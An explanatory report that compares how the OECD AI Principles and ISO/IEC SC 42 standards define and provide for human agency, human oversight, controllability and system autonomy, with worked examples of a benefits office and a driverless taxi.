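# Human agency, oversight and system autonomy in the OECD AI Principles and ISO/IEC standards

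## What the OECD and ISO/IEC documents are and how far they bind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor and control an AI system. Examples are a radiologist who checks a computer's reading of a scan before acting on it, and a bank that monitors its loan-scoring software for months and withdraws it when the scores go wrong. Human agency is a person's capacity to make informed choices and act on them. It also matters for the people the system affects, such as the patient or the loan applicant. The scope for both oversight and agency depends on how far the system acts without human involvement, which is roughly what most people mean by its autonomy.

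Much of the international vocabulary for human agency, oversight and system autonomy comes from two sets of documents. One is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries. The other comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards. Both sets provide for people to direct, watch and stop automated systems, but they use different terms and sometimes use the same term in different senses. They also differ a good deal in legal weight. The OECD text is a political commitment, and several of the ISO/IEC documents are surveys that contain no rules.

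### The OECD Recommendation

The AI Principles are the first part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

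The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Under the current definition, an AI system runs on a machine and works out from its input how to produce predictions, decisions, content or other outputs, in pursuit of objectives that may be explicit or implicit. On 3 May 2024 the Council revised the principles themselves. Among other changes, it addressed misuse and misinformation, and it provided for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

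Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD AI Principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). By the 2024 revision there were 47 adhering jurisdictions, including the European Union, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the OECD.

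The Recommendation's five principles are for the adhering governments and for "AI actors", whom the OECD defines as those who play an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate one. A hospital that buys and uses an AI diagnostic tool is therefore an AI actor, as is the tool's developer. The patient is a "stakeholder", a wider class that includes everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. A second part of the text makes five recommendations to governments on national policy and international co-operation. One of these is to promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, which ISO and IEC develop.

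None of this is law. The OECD Council can adopt binding Decisions, but here it chose a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as "not legally binding". A Recommendation expresses a political commitment and an expectation that adherents will do their best. It gives the patient no claim against the hospital. *Evolving with innovation* defends the choice by arguing that countries differ in culture and economy and need to fit the principles into their own law at a pace they can manage. That is reasonable for a text with adherents as different as Japan and Brazil, but it also means that two adhering governments can require quite different things of a hospital. The main check is that the OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

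According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States have used its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in legislation or regulation. Once a legislature copies a definition into a statute, the wording is binding in that jurisdiction, even if the document it came from is not.

### SC 42 and its kinds of document

The AI standards are written by SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC technical committee on information technology. JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42's voting members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members and six published documents; *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page in iTeh's online standards catalogue, now lists 45 documents.

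The OECD has no vote in this work, but ISO lists it as one of SC 42's liaison organisations, together with the European Commission, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. An OECD speaker gave a keynote at SC 42's spring 2021 meeting, where the committee agreed to ballot a new project on the controllability of AI systems. A project on human oversight followed in April 2023.

SC 42 publishes several kinds of document, identified by the letters in front of the number. A technical report ("TR") collects information, for instance on the state of the art. Under the current procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Publishing one takes a simple majority of the participating members who vote. A technical specification ("TS") can contain requirements but is provisional, because the subject is still developing or the committee could not yet agree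 on a full standard. Publishing one takes a two-thirds majority. A specification may later become a standard. For example, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems* is due to replace a technical specification of 2024.

A number with no such letters belongs to an International Standard, which has the strictest approval process. The committee must first reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. National bodies then vote on a draft for twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If only participating members vote, approval therefore takes three votes in four. If the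 committee makes technical changes after the vote, a further ballot follows.

### "Shall" and "should"

How far a sentence in a standard binds depends on its verb. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which contains the drafting rules for all these documents, reserves "shall" for requirements. Anyone who claims to conform to a document has to meet every requirement that applies. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without excluding others. Suppose a standard for warehouse robots provided that the robot *shall* stop within a second of an operator's command, and that operators *should* practise the stop every month. A maker whose robot took three seconds to stop could not claim conformance, but a warehouse could still claim it if its operators never practised.

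Requirements must also be verifiable. The drafting rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because no test can show whether a product meets them. Under the same rules, it is better to specify performance than design. A standard for the robot would therefore specify the stopping time and let the maker choose between a red button and a voice command.

The OECD principles use "should" throughout, but the word has a different force there than in an ISO/IEC document. An ISO/IEC committee can choose between "should" and the stronger "shall", so a reader can infer from "should" that the committee decided against "shall". The OECD Council had no such choice in a Recommendation, so its "should" expresses the full political commitment. Many of the principles also include qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art". "As appropriate" would fail the ISO/IEC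 test for a requirement because nobody can measure it. Anyone who wants to make an OECD principle auditable has to supply the missing threshold, and much of the work of the technical standards is supplying such thresholds.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The ISO/IEC drafting rules state that a document does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can create that obligation by referring to it. A contract is the simplest way to do this. If a hospital writes a technical specification into its purchase terms, a supplier that fails to meet any of the specification's requirements is in breach of contract.

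Certification creates market pressure to follow a standard, because customers may demand a certificate. An outside auditor issues the certificate after examining an organisation against the standard's requirements. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers the management system an organisation uses to govern its development and use of AI. In autumn 2022, before that standard was published, SC 42 agreed to ballot a companion project with requirements for the auditing bodies. An organisation cannot be certified against a technical report, because it contains no requirements.

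National and regional bodies may adopt an international standard as their own, as the Slovenian standards institute did in May 2026 with the European version of ISO/IEC 42001, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Adoption alone leaves the standard voluntary, but it gives legislators and regulators a local text to cite. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are also generally expected to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. European bodies are drafting a standard of their own on human oversight, which reached public comment in Britain in July 2026 as BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

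Courts may also give standards legal force, though less predictably. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warn that judges and contractual partners may treat even the non-binding content of a standard as something a firm knew about and had to observe. They advise committees to decide clearly whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider leaving the matter out. By the same logic, even a technical report could matter in a dispute, because it often describes the state of the art, and several duties in the OECD principles depend on the state of the art.

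### Trustworthiness

Both sets of documents use the term "trustworthy". The OECD puts it in the heading of its principles but never defines it, so a trustworthy system is, in effect, one that meets the five principles. SC 42 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" in ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020).

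The second half of that definition separates trustworthiness from trust, which the same report defines as the degree of confidence that a user or other stakeholder has in a system. Patients may trust a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested, but their confidence does not make it trustworthy under this definition. Under the first half, what trustworthiness requires depends on who the stakeholders are and what they expect. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it. If patients expect a doctor to review each diagnosis, a tool that leaves no room for review falls short, but the definition by itself does not require review if nobody expects it. The definition is therefore a weak basis for a duty of human oversight, because people can come to expect less oversight as they get used to automation.

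ISO/IEC add a list of characteristics that may contribute, among them reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and transparency. The list is open-ended but does not include human oversight or controllability. Controllability is the property that lets a person or other authorised agent intervene in a system's functioning. The table of contents places it much later, under "Mitigation measures", between explainability and the reduction of bias, with a short subclause on control points for a human in the loop. In 2020, then, SC 42 treated human control mainly as one of several remedies for the weaknesses of AI systems. Four years later, ISO/IEC published a separate document on controllability, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200.

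### Current editions

TR 24028 is still in its first edition, and its ISO/IEC catalogue entry lists no successor. However, JTC 1 is working on a broader document, *Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, which covers information technology in general and may eventually affect the definition.

The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*), dates from July 2022 and is less settled because two amendments are in progress. Voting on the draft of Amendment 1, which covers generative AI, closed in November 2025, and the European version is planned for publication on 17 March 2027. Amendment 2 entered the work programme in October 2025. The 2022 definitions remain current until the amendments are published.

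ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is a draft International Standard. It went to ballot on 24 November 2025, and its wording can still change before publication. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that mirrors SC 42, lists TS 8200 as published, along with two technical reports that bear on human control. TR 24368 covers ethical and societal concerns, and TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly.

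ISO sells most of these texts (TR 24028 costs 196 Swiss francs for 43 pages), but the free official previews include the definitions and opening clauses. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free.

| Document | Type | Date and state | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Intergovernmental recommendation, not legally binding | May 2019; revised November 2023 and May 2024 | Human agency and oversight, without definitions; autonomy as a matter of degree |
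| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical report | May 2020, first edition | Trustworthiness; controllability as a mitigation measure |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | International Standard | July 2022; two amendments in progress | Autonomy, heteronomy (operation under external control) and automation |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Technical report | 2022 | Human control as an ethical concern |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard | 2023 | Duties of an organisation that develops or uses AI |
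| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | 2024 | Automation and control as factors in functional safety |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | 2024 | Controllability, control points and transfer of control |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft International Standard | Ballot opened November 2025 | Human oversight |

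## Human agency in the OECD principles and the ISO/IEC reports

The OECD uses the phrase "human agency" only once in its AI principles, in principle 1.2, and does not define it. Readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding sentence, the neighbouring principles, and European guidelines that used the same phrase five years earlier.

### The OECD wording

Principle 1.2 concerns the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Part (a) lists the values that AI actors should respect, including freedom, dignity, privacy and the "autonomy of individuals". Under part (b), they should protect these values through safeguards, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", that suit the context and reflect the state of the art.

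This commits them to less than it may seem to. "Such as" makes human agency and oversight an example of a safeguard, so a hospital that protected its patients' rights by other means could still claim to follow the principle. "Capacity" means that people can exercise agency or oversight, even if nobody does. A hospital has this capacity if its doctors are free to overrule a diagnostic tool, even if they never do. The reference to the state of the art excuses developers when nobody yet knows how to make a system's behaviour intelligible to its users, but more is expected of them as methods improve.

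Until May 2024, the OECD's example of a safeguard was "capacity for human determination". Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, list its replacement among the substantial amendments to principle 1.2. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision. An OECD commentary on the 2019 text explained it as a "human in the loop", meaning that the system's action takes effect only when a person approves or performs it. The new phrase is less strict, because a person can oversee a system without approving each action. It is also broader, because people who don't oversee the system, such as patients and loan applicants, can still have agency. But the commentary also recommended capacity for "human intervention and oversight", so the two versions may differ less in practice than in wording.

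The OECD said it made the amendment to address misuse. In a report to its Council on the first five years of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) pointed out that people can repurpose an AI system for tasks outside its design, exploit it for cyber-attacks or disinformation, or misuse it by mistake. It proposed safeguards that include human agency and oversight throughout the system's life. The risk of misuse explains the word "oversight" better than the word "agency". If staff start using a diagnostic tool on children when its developer tested it only on adults, a supervisor who monitors its use may notice and stop them. It is less clear how agency would help, and the OECD gave no reason in the report for preferring "agency" to "determination".

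A smaller amendment added "of individuals" to "autonomy" in the list of values. This makes clear that the value concerns people, which was ambiguous before because the definition of an AI system in the same text refers to the "levels of autonomy" of machines.

### Information, challenge and override

People need to know that a system is in use before they can make an informed choice about it. Under principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware when they are interacting with an AI system, including at work. "Where feasible and useful", AI actors should also give plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it. They should give people adversely affected by an output information that enables them to challenge it.

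The 2024 revision loosened the link between explanation and challenge. Under the 2019 text, people could challenge an outcome based on a plain explanation of the factors and logic behind it. The explanation now also covers the sources of the data, but its stated purpose is to help people understand the output, and the provision on challenge refers only to "information". Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite change, which clearly contradicts the two OECD texts. The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output" in both provisions. For a loan applicant, the output may be a credit score and the outcome a refusal, so the newer wording fits less well where a bank employee makes the final decision on the machine's advice.

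Under Principle 1.4(b), added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. For example, a doctor could override a diagnostic tool by entering a different diagnosis, an engineer could repair it by correcting a fault or retraining the model, and the hospital could decommission it by taking it out of service. The OECD linked the provision to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

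Provision 1.4(b) does not specify who or what should override the system. A background note published with the Recommendation refers to "human interaction", but the OECD distinguishes such material from the legal text. An automatic cut-off that shut down a faulty warehouse robot would satisfy the wording of 1.4(b) alone. The provision therefore supports a person's ability to stop a system only if the people who implement it interpret it as requiring a human.

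### The European guidelines

The phrase "human agency and oversight" was already established in Europe when the OECD took it up. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) used both terms in a first draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018, but kept them apart. Human oversight came under "Governance of AI Autonomy", one of ten requirements for trustworthy AI. The group wanted more or earlier human intervention where a system had a greater impact on society, and it wanted people who use AI at work to be free to depart from the system's recommendation. A separate requirement, respect for human autonomy, dealt with manipulation. The group was concerned that highly personalised products can steer people's choices, and it wanted systems to support the preferences users set for themselves.

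The word "agency" appeared in another part of the draft, where the group summed up the ethical principle of autonomy as "Preserve Human Agency", meaning freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems. Consumers and users would have the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know when they were dealing with an AI system, to opt out and to withdraw. A footnote extended the idea to workers, who would have a say, individually and collectively, in how AI systems operate at their workplace. The OECD principles provide for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, but contain no right to opt out or withdraw.

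More than 500 comments followed. In the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group cut the ten requirements to seven and made "human agency and oversight" the first. It has three parts, according to PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from a European research project:

- **Fundamental rights.** Where a system could hamper people's rights, its developers should assess the effects before they build it.
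- **Human agency.** Users should be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems, and the systems should help them choose in accordance with their own goals.
- **Human oversight.** People supervise the system, in arrangements that the group classified by the person's position in or on the loop.

The group gave "agency" a specific meaning, which the OECD never did. In the group's account, agency belongs mainly to the user and requires both information and a system that serves the user's goals. The EU later made the oversight part a legal duty for high-risk systems in Article 14 of its AI Act.

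The OECD cannot have taken its 2019 wording from the final guidelines, because its committee approved the draft Recommendation in mid-March 2019 and the guidelines appeared on 8 April. By 2024 the European phrase was familiar to people who worked on AI policy, which is probably why the OECD adopted it, though it did not credit the expert group when it explained the amendment.

### What the OECD offers by way of practice

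A hospital that wanted to provide "capacity for human agency" would find few instructions from the OECD. The OECD commentary on the 2019 text mentions human rights impact assessments, human rights due diligence, a human in the loop, codes of conduct, and quality labels or certificates. The 2024 report to the Council adds examples from adhering countries:

- Dutch public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use algorithms.
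- Canadian federal institutions must complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions.
- Norwegian public bodies must explain their decisions about individuals, which supports complaints and appeals.
- Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms that the city uses.
- In France, Germany and Italy, employers need the prior agreement of worker representatives before they monitor staff with digital technologies, including AI.

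The last example comes closest to agency in the European draft's sense, because workers can refuse. The others mostly protect rights or supply information. These are useful conditions for agency, but none tests whether people can actually make an informed choice and act on it. Several examples are binding law, but the OECD reports that adherents have responded to the human rights risks under principle 1.2 mainly with non-binding guidelines and initiatives.

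In *Evolving with innovation*, its article on the 2024 update to the AI Principles, the OECD explains that it avoided the word "ethics" because ethics vary between cultures, and chose more specific terms to give clear standards that people can act on. The principles do not define "human agency", so the term does not meet that aim.

### Whose agency

The phrase is vague partly because it can refer to different people. In a public office that pays housing benefit, for example, a caseworker decides each claim using a software assessment, a systems manager runs the software and can switch it off, and the decision affects the claimant.

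| Person | What agency requires | Most relevant OECD provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker, who decides with the system | Enough information to judge a recommendation, and freedom to depart from it | 1.2(b), 1.3 |
| The systems manager, who operates it | Knowledge of how the system is behaving, and the means and authority to stop it | 1.2(b), 1.4(b) |
| The claimant, who is subject to the decision | Knowledge that the office uses software, a chance to correct the facts, and a way to contest the result | 1.2(a), 1.3 |

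A measure that helps one of these people may do nothing for the others or even work against them. If caseworkers may depart from the software's recommendation whenever they like, they have more agency, but a claimant's result depends more on which caseworker handles the claim.

Sometimes the same person makes decisions with a system, oversees it and is affected by it. A driver using an automated parking system, for example, can stop it by braking and suffers the consequences if the car hits a wall. Strengthening the driver's oversight then also strengthens the driver's agency, so the OECD's phrase fits well. It fits less well when the overseer and the person affected are strangers, as they usually are in a benefits office, a bank or a court.

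### Whether oversight protects agency

By pairing the two terms, the OECD and the European expert group suggest that oversight is a way of protecting agency. Neither spells out an argument, but it would have to go roughly like this:

1. An automated system can settle something important in a person's life without anybody having chosen the result.
2. An overseer who understands the system and has the authority to overrule it can prevent this.
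3. With such an overseer in place, a human choice therefore determines the result.
4. Oversight therefore preserves human agency.

Premise 2 assumes a good deal about what overseers can do in practice. Even if it is true, the argument up to step 3 establishes only that the overseer exercises agency. The conclusion in step 4 seems to cover the person affected by the decision as well, which requires a further premise that this person can influence the overseer's choice.

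The benefits office shows what happens when that premise is false. The software might recommend refusing a claim because last year's tax records put the claimant's income above the limit, even though she lost her job in March. The caseworker reads the file, finds that the figure matches the tax records and confirms the refusal. He has the training, time and authority to overrule the software, and would have done so if he had seen an error. The decision has human oversight throughout, but the claimant has no say in it, because nobody told her that software had assessed her claim or which figure counted against her, and nobody asked what she earns now.

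A more careful caseworker might not have helped, because only the claimant knew the missing fact. The office could give her more agency without any official looking at the case, by showing her the income figure, letting her upload her dismissal letter to correct it, and having the software recalculate the claim. Oversight is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the claimant's agency, though it may still be useful for other reasons, such as catching errors that claimants cannot see.

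The rules of the benefit determine who qualifies, so claimants never decided their own entitlement, with or without software, and agency cannot mean that everyone who applies is paid. But claimants can reasonably want to know the case against them and to answer it before they lose their home, and the caseworker's confirmation does not let them do either.

A defender of the OECD text can reply that oversight does not have to protect the claimant's agency alone. The OECD Council describes its principles as complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. Under principle 1.3, the office should make the claimant aware of the software, explain the income figure and give her the information she needs to challenge the output. Under principle 1.5, on accountability, it should be able to trace the data and processes behind the output to respond to her inquiry. When she discovers that the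 figure is out of date, she sends in her dismissal letter and the caseworker looks again. The missing premise is now true, because she can influence the overseer.

This is a good reply, but the OECD text closes only part of the gap. Principle 1.3 is about supplying information, and nothing in the principles specifically provides for anyone to hear the challenge, decide it within a certain time or correct the decision. The principle calls for an explanation only "where feasible and useful", and the explanation may arrive only after the refusal, when the rent is already due. National law has to supply the rest. In Norway, public bodies must give reasons and people can appeal, so the claimant has a real say. In a country that implemented only the wording of principle 1.3, she might receive an excellent explanation but find that nobody is responsible for considering her response.

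### "Human control of technology" in TR 24368

SC 42 addressed the subject as "human control of technology", one of the themes it used to group ethical concerns in its technical report ISO/IEC TR 24368, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022). The grouping follows a survey by the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, of 36 sets of AI principles from 2016 to 2019. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023).

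The aim of the theme is to keep important decisions subject to human review. SC 42 describes how designers can enable people affected by automated decisions to request and receive such a review. It adds that a qualified person may be required to authorise the decisions of high-risk systems, and that people may be able to opt in or out of automated decisions altogether. This is better for the benefits claimant than the OECD principles, because she can pursue her challenge through a human review and because the opt-out restores an idea from the European draft.

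None of it is a duty, however, because a technical report cannot contain requirements or recommendations. The effect is visible in a sentence SC 42 borrowed from the European expert group, which wrote that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*. SC 42 repeated the sentence almost word for word but replaced "should" with "can", which turned a demand into an observation about what AI systems are able to do.

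Later in the report, SC 42 lists questions for organisations that build or use AI. Those under the theme "human control of technology" ask whether the system needs a qualified human in the loop, whether it has measures against misuse, whether its documentation specifies where and for whom it works well, and whether a human operator can safely take over. These questions cover operators and the conditions of use, but not a person's ability to request a review or opt out, which SC 42 included in its description of the theme.

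The questions that would help the claimant are spread across other headings. One under community involvement matches her case exactly, since it is whether there is "sufficient oversight" when an organisation uses AI to determine eligibility for public benefits. Another under that heading is whether human assistance is available to the system's users. Under the rule of law, SC 42 asks whether a person can legally examine and contest the reasoning behind an algorithmic decision. Under human rights, the questions include whether people have a means of redress and whether the organisation assesses and reports effects on a data subject's "autonomy and agency". On accountability, the report also covers ways to challenge AI decisions, and remedies for harmful ones when no challenge or appeal is possible. An office that considered only the questions on human control could answer them all satisfactorily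 and still give the claimant no say.

### The ISO/IEC definition of agency

TR 24368 defines "agency" as the "ability to define one's goals and act upon them". SC 42 took the definition from ISO's *Clean cookstoves and clean cooking solutions — Vocabulary* (2018), where it belongs to a group of terms for "social measures". The definition is general enough to use outside that field.

The ISO/IEC definition of agency fits automated decisions poorly because it doesn't require a person to be informed. The claimant had a goal, to keep her home, and acted on it by applying for the benefit. Under this definition she arguably had agency all along, although she knew nothing about how the office would decide. The European expert group's account handles her case better because it requires a choice to be informed.

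SC 42 defines "agency" but does not appear to define "human agency" in any of its documents. Under labour practices, it mentions assurances that AI systems "do not negatively affect human agency, liberty and dignity", without explaining how human agency differs from agency.

The committee is now preparing advice on how to act on the concerns that TR 24368 only describes. The draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*, is for any organisation that develops or uses AI systems that could harm individuals or society. Its published scope does not mention agency. ISO/IEC first put the document to a ballot in May 2023 as a proposed International Standard. It is now a draft technical specification, number 22443, and ISO/IEC registered the text for formal approval on 18 May 2026.

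In the meantime, organisations can use ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. Before putting its software into service, a benefits office could use such an assessment to check whether claimants can see the figures that count against them, correct them and get a second decision.

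## What counts as an autonomous system

Machine autonomy is distinct from the autonomy of individuals. The OECD treats machine autonomy as a matter of degree, while SC 42 classifies a system as either autonomous or not. It is doubtful whether any system in use today is autonomous by SC 42's definition.

### The definitions

SC 42 has defined autonomy twice. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning". According to a note, such systems "are not subject to external control or oversight". Systems often meet only one of these conditions, self-learning or freedom from outside control, and so are not autonomous under the 2020 definition. For example, an administrator can still adjust a spam filter that learned its rules from millions of messages, and a mechanical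 timer running unsupervised in an empty building has learned nothing.

The report uses "autonomy" inconsistently. It includes another ISO standard's definition of a robot as a programmed mechanism "with a degree of autonomy". This conflicts with treating autonomy as the result of learning and as a complete absence of control and oversight, because a programmed mechanism need not have learned anything and a complete absence cannot vary by degree.

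SC 42 changed course in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines three related terms:

- An autonomous system is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" with no intervention, control or oversight from outside.
- A heteronomous system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".
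- An automated system "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions.

The standard no longer includes learning in its definition of autonomy. It defines "continuous learning" separately, as training that takes place while the system is operating. It now defines a robot as an "automation system", without requiring any degree of autonomy.

Autonomy depends on what a system can change and heteronomy on the conditions under which it operates, so the two are not strict opposites. On a literal reading, the timer in the empty building is neither autonomous nor heteronomous, because it cannot change its goal and nobody supervises it.

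The OECD treats autonomy as a matter of degree in its Recommendation, under which AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". A memorandum published in March 2024 explains these terms (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *What is AI?*, which summarises the memorandum, defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. This definition is circular because it refers to delegating autonomy, but its main idea is clear enough, namely that a system is more autonomous when people are less involved.

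What the OECD calls autonomy is roughly what SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, calls automation. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A note in ISO/IEC 22989 has the same sentence, except that the last word is "automation".

The European Union's definition follows the OECD's. While the AI Act was in its final legislative stage, Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the EU expected to adopt the revised OECD definition. The Act as passed in 2024 covers machine-based systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, so a system with only a little autonomy can fall under it.

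SC 42 treats autonomy as all-or-nothing, which is unusual even within ISO. ISO has a standard on "levels of automation and autonomy" for earth-moving machinery (ISO, 2025) and guidance on classifying the "level of autonomy" of medical electrical equipment. A British aviation vocabulary (BSI, 2024) defines autonomy as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control.

### The driverless taxi

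A driverless taxi carries passengers across a city. The passenger enters a destination in an app. The company restricts the car to streets it has mapped and to weather in which it has tested the car. Its staff watch the fleet from a control room and can order any car to pull over.

For the OECD, this taxi is highly autonomous because it steers, brakes and changes lanes without human involvement. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it is only automated, because the passenger chose its goal, the company chose its domain of use, and the car cannot change either. It is also heteronomous, because it operates under the control room's oversight. Better driving would not change its ISO/IEC classification. It would count as autonomous only if it could, without outside involvement, extend its service to the next city or start delivering parcels instead of people.

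If the control room were closed and nobody outside could control or oversee the car, it would arguably be autonomous under SC 42's 2020 definition, provided it had learned its driving rules. It would still not meet SC 42's 2022 definition, because its goal and domain would remain fixed.

| Source of the definition | What autonomy depends on | Taxi with a control room | Taxi without one |
|---|---|---|---|
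| OECD, 2024 memorandum | How far the system learns or acts without people | Highly autonomous | Somewhat more autonomous |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Self-learned rules, with no external control or oversight | Not autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change goal or intended domain of use unsupervised | Automated and heteronomous | Automated, not autonomous |

The choice of definition could matter a great deal in a law or contract. A city council's ban on "autonomous taxis" would take this one off the road if the by-law used the OECD definition, but would not affect it if the by-law cited ISO/IEC 22989. A manufacturer of driverless cars could also truthfully state that none of its products was autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense.

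The standard for road vehicles, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, uses "automation" in the names of its higher levels, up to "full driving automation". bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, prefers "automated driving" in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, reasoning that automation applies to an activity rather than a vehicle.

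The same entry criticises the ISO/IEC 22989 definition. According to bidt, an autonomous system under this definition decides which goal to pursue as well as how to reach it, and it is unclear how such a goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system. In other definitions, the system is given its goal. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation without detailed programming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) framework for unmanned vehicles refers to goals assigned by a human operator or another system. The taxi would fit both the acatech and NIST definitions.

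The ISO/IEC definition has some merit, because engineers assess a system's safety for a particular purpose and set of conditions. If the system can change these unsupervised, the assessment may no longer apply, which is a more serious problem than having no driver. But SC 42's definition departs from ordinary usage, and most readers who see the word "autonomous" in a news story or a sales brochure will think of a driverless taxi.

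### Heteronomy with "no external control"

SC 42 used the 2022 vocabulary again in the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to its introduction, heteronomous systems "range over a spectrum from no external control to direct control". Including systems with no external control is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires a heteronomous system to be under an external constraint.

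One way to reconcile them is to read the definition as listing intervention, control and oversight as alternatives. While the taxi drives normally, nobody outside is controlling it, but staff in the control room are watching and could intervene, so the taxi is heteronomous with no external control at that moment. This reading does not help with the timer in the empty building, which is under no constraint of any kind. The sentence may be a leftover, since an earlier project description listed by the AI Standards Hub contains it, with a reference to a draft of ISO/IEC 22989.

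The meaning of "external" is also unclear. In TS 8200, an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC treats a controllable system as a "system of systems", in which one part does the AI work and another, which counts as an external agent, makes the system controllable. An emergency-braking computer could therefore be external to the taxi's driving software even if the same company built both and installed them in the same car. On this reading, a system can be heteronomous without any person being involved, so anyone who wants human oversight has to require it separately.

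### Whether any deployed system is autonomous

One could argue that no system in use is autonomous in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989. Under that definition, an autonomous system must be able to change its goal or its intended domain of use unsupervised. The argument also depends on the claims that people set the goal and domain of every system they deploy, and that no deployed system can change either one unsupervised.

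The definition is not entirely clear, partly because the standard's list of general AI terms includes neither "goal" nor "intended domain of use". If "intended" refers to the maker's intention, a machine can leave its intended domain but cannot modify it, because it cannot change what its maker intended. SC 42 presumably meant a system that changes the range of conditions in which it operates. The committee's secretariat has acknowledged the difficulty. ISO's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, a proposal for a new technical specification, lists "intended domain of use" among similar terms that could be confused, such as "intended use" and "context of use". According to the proposal, some SC 42 documents use terms without clear definitions. The proposal's target date for publication was December 2026.

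The definitions support the claim that people set the goals. ISO/IEC defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD used the same phrase in 2019 but replaced it in 2023 with "explicit or implicit objectives". According to Digital Watch, the OECD made the change to recognise that AI systems can learn new objectives. The OECD still maintains that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the system's development.

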